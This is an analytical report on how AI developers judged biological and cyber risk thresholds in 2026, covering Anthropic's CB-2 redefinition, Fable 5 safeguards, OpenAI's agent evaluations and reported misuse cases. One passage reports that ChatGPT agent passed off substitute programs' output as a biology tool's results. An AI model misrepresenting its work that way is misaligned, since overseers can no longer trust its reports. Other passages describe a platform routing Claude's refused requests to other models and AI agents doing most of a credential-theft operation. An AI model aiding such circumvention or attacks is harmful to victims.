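Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and covers much the same danger as the threshold behind ASL-3. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, the company concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic made about Opus 4. But saving experts time is only indirect evidence of help to novices, who may be unable to use the same information.

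In February 2026, Anthropic also adopted a policy that put less weight on using such findings to rule capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*. This matters partly because Mythos Preview saturated many of the concrete tests, which left more of the decision to judgement.

The judgement was hardest for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic relied on experts, who found serious weaknesses in the model. When they proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly, the Hindustan Times reports, and one evaluator said it suggested steps that would "actually guarantee failure". These observations are useful, but they don't show how often an expert team would notice the bad advice and still benefit from the rest.

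By June 2026, Anthropic was less sure of this judgement for Mythos 5, though it still placed the model below CB-2. The following month, it reached the same formal result for Claude Opus 5, which it judged to have CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic says it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as also having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 in the meantime. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams, while the new one covers models that could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its specialists. In its August risk report,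 Anthropic says that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the old wording, that admission would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that the models were below CB-2.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts AI substituting for scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A team that already has its experts could use AI to work faster or try more designs, and that possibility would get less attention under the new wording.

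Anthropic thus treated doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it brought in ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the lower one. In 2026, it didn't declare that a model had crossed the higher one, despite growing uncertainty. It still restricted the models heavily, launching Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked.

### Different evidence for biology and cyber attack

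OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent covers one model in both biology and cyber attack, so the evidence used in the two fields can be compared directly. For biology, OpenAI relied mainly on written questions and experts' opinions. For cyber attack, it used more than 100 hacking challenges and a simulated network, all agent tasks. The model performed about as well as o3 on these, so OpenAI rated its cyber capability below High.

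The biological evidence included agent tasks as well as written tests. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent several such tasks, including Fragment Design, which it completed perfectly on nearly every run. It did worse with a biological design tool, which it couldn't install or run. It wrote substitute programs instead and misrepresented their output as the tool's results. On-screen trials informed only some decisions in biology. Anthropic used them for Opus 4, but OpenAI lists none among its evaluations of ChatGPT agent.

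OpenAI relied more on agent tasks when it assessed Astra's cyber capability. In August 2026, it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. By then it had evidence from expert testing and from tasks in which the model built working attacks.

Nobody has used laboratory evidence to make the equivalent move in biology. The Critical classification is better supported than the High one because a cyber agent can carry out an attack itself, although Astra failed to break into fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

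### What the laboratory trial changed

Before the results came out, Anthropic said the larger study it was co-sponsoring would be important to its assessment of risk. The clearest change afterwards was among forecasters, though only a minority of those who saw the results lowered their risk estimates.

The researchers drew different lessons. Joe Torres told the Hindustan Times that the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti stressed that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that some novices had completed the work at all. These views are compatible, since Torres was talking about how much AI added and Righetti about how hard the work is for someone with a laboratory and an internet connection. Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more, but the trial didn't include them.

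No developer appears to have relaxed its safeguards because of the trial. Active Site published the results in February 2026, and four months later Anthropic released Fable 5 with its broadest biological restrictions yet. Anthropic had newer models by then than those tested, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. A developer whose policy required it to rule out danger would therefore have had little reason to remove its safeguards.

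Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards on 7 August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it wanted to stop blocking harmless questions about subjects such as symptoms and laboratory results. When a classifier flags a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. After Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, the system passed questions to Opus 5 about 85% less often in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

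The announcement doesn't mention the Active Site trial. It claims that Anthropic's assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. This claim is firmer than what the company said about Opus 4, but no published laboratory trial supports it.

The size of the reduction is also evidence about the downside of acting early. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either good or harmful ends. If so, most of the original blocks gave little protection. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Users in other fields therefore got access sooner, but those asking about biology faced the extra blocks.

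Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 continued in the same direction. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's biological safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's but block fewer requests unnecessarily, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to organisations approved for cyber security or life-science research.

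### Reports of attempted misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, drawn from what people had asked its models to do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered potentially dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked much less than press reports suggested when they presented the cases as blocked attempts to build weapons.

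| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more harmful | The classifier blocked the original grant request; after the first bans, Claude helped edit related research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Two weaker models helped with data analysis, study design and writing for several weeks |
| How orthopoxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
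| A collection of animal venoms | Claude helped build it and a system for optimising toxins |
| Redesigning toxins | Claude helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the users had already received most of the help. Its classifier allowed the work in the last two cases because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were trained researchers studying new compounds. The cases therefore show a gap in the safeguards as well as attempts to get around them.

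These cases don't establish that anybody was building a weapon. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. It was suspicious of the chikungunya project partly because of plans to do the work at a military research institute. But Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, acknowledged in an interview that the company did not know whether anyone planned to turn the results into a weapon, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

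The cases also don't show how much Claude mattered. There was no control group, because Anthropic could see only the researchers who used its models. These researchers had training and, in some cases, probably laboratories and virus samples. Without Claude, they might have worked more slowly, made more mistakes or done almost the same thing. Anthropic estimated that the uplift to the bird flu project was limited and mainly clerical, but it was judging its own model's help and had not seen what happened in the laboratory.

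The chikungunya case also shows that blocking a request may not prevent an experiment. The researchers reached Claude through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer had arranged for other companies' models to answer requests that Claude refused. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform was back within days. Measuring the effect of the block would require knowing how good the other models' answers were and what the researchers did with them.

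Generalizing from these cases is even harder because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can't count users it didn't detect. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for dual-use work, and says they are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats".

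The cyber cases in the same publication are stronger evidence because there were victims. One criminal group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 corporate networks, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic also links a suspected Russian espionage operation to the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records. These cases show that attackers have used AI in successful operations, but they don't measure uplift either, since skilled criminals stole data before AI existed. Investigators can at least examine which steps the agents carried out and how long those steps took.

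### Government steps

In autumn 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. It aims to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and seek to provide trusted access to its models. The lab is part of a wider £165 million national initiative.

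A permanent institution could supply the staff and continuity that laboratory trials have lacked, although the two aims don't commit it to running such trials. Its funding also creates a conflict of interest. If the companies pay the full amount, two-thirds of its money will come from developers whose models it may need to criticise. Publishing its methods in advance and its results regardless of outcome would reduce that problem.

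Governments may also have to decide which experiments are acceptable, and some of the evidence sceptics ask for may never exist. The Active Site trial used a harmless virus, so it couldn't show whether AI helps people make a real pathogen. But producing parts of a biological weapon to find out would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Hindustan Times. In 2025, a team at Microsoft designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to show that such sequences could get past the checks at companies that make DNA. The team had been warned that others might interpret making the sequences as weapons development, and did not make any.

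The case for screening DNA orders depends less on knowing how much AI helps, because screening would apply to novices and experts alike, whichever model they used. It would do little to stop a laboratory that already has the pathogen. Scientists and leading AI companies have urged the United States to require makers of DNA and DNA-making machines to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records. Congress has not passed such a law.

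### Disagreement over the response

Some critics think the warnings go beyond the evidence. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos's account of a New York Times analysis. He is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data, which can design viruses that don't exist in nature. Transformer also says the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems.

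Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told the New York Times that chatbots offer a malicious user much more than a search engine does, because the user can keep asking follow-up questions and get help with problems. The Active Site trial gave novices this kind of help and found no significant benefit, but it used older models and lasted only eight weeks.

Others think the precautions are too weak or too late. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official who reviewed Anthropic's misuse report before publication, wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. The Hindustan Times suggests that developers may need to release models more slowly, and withhold a model that shows a large jump in biological capability until researchers know what it lets people do. By contrast, NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classifying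 ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

Researchers have also criticised what developers test. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work that most evaluations focus on. Hailey Wingo, of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, worries that current AI could suggest where crowds gather and where a pathogen would spread most easily. She thinks this may be a bigger near-term danger than designing a weapon. An attacker who already had a pathogen could use that help without any of the skills that the Active Site trial measured.
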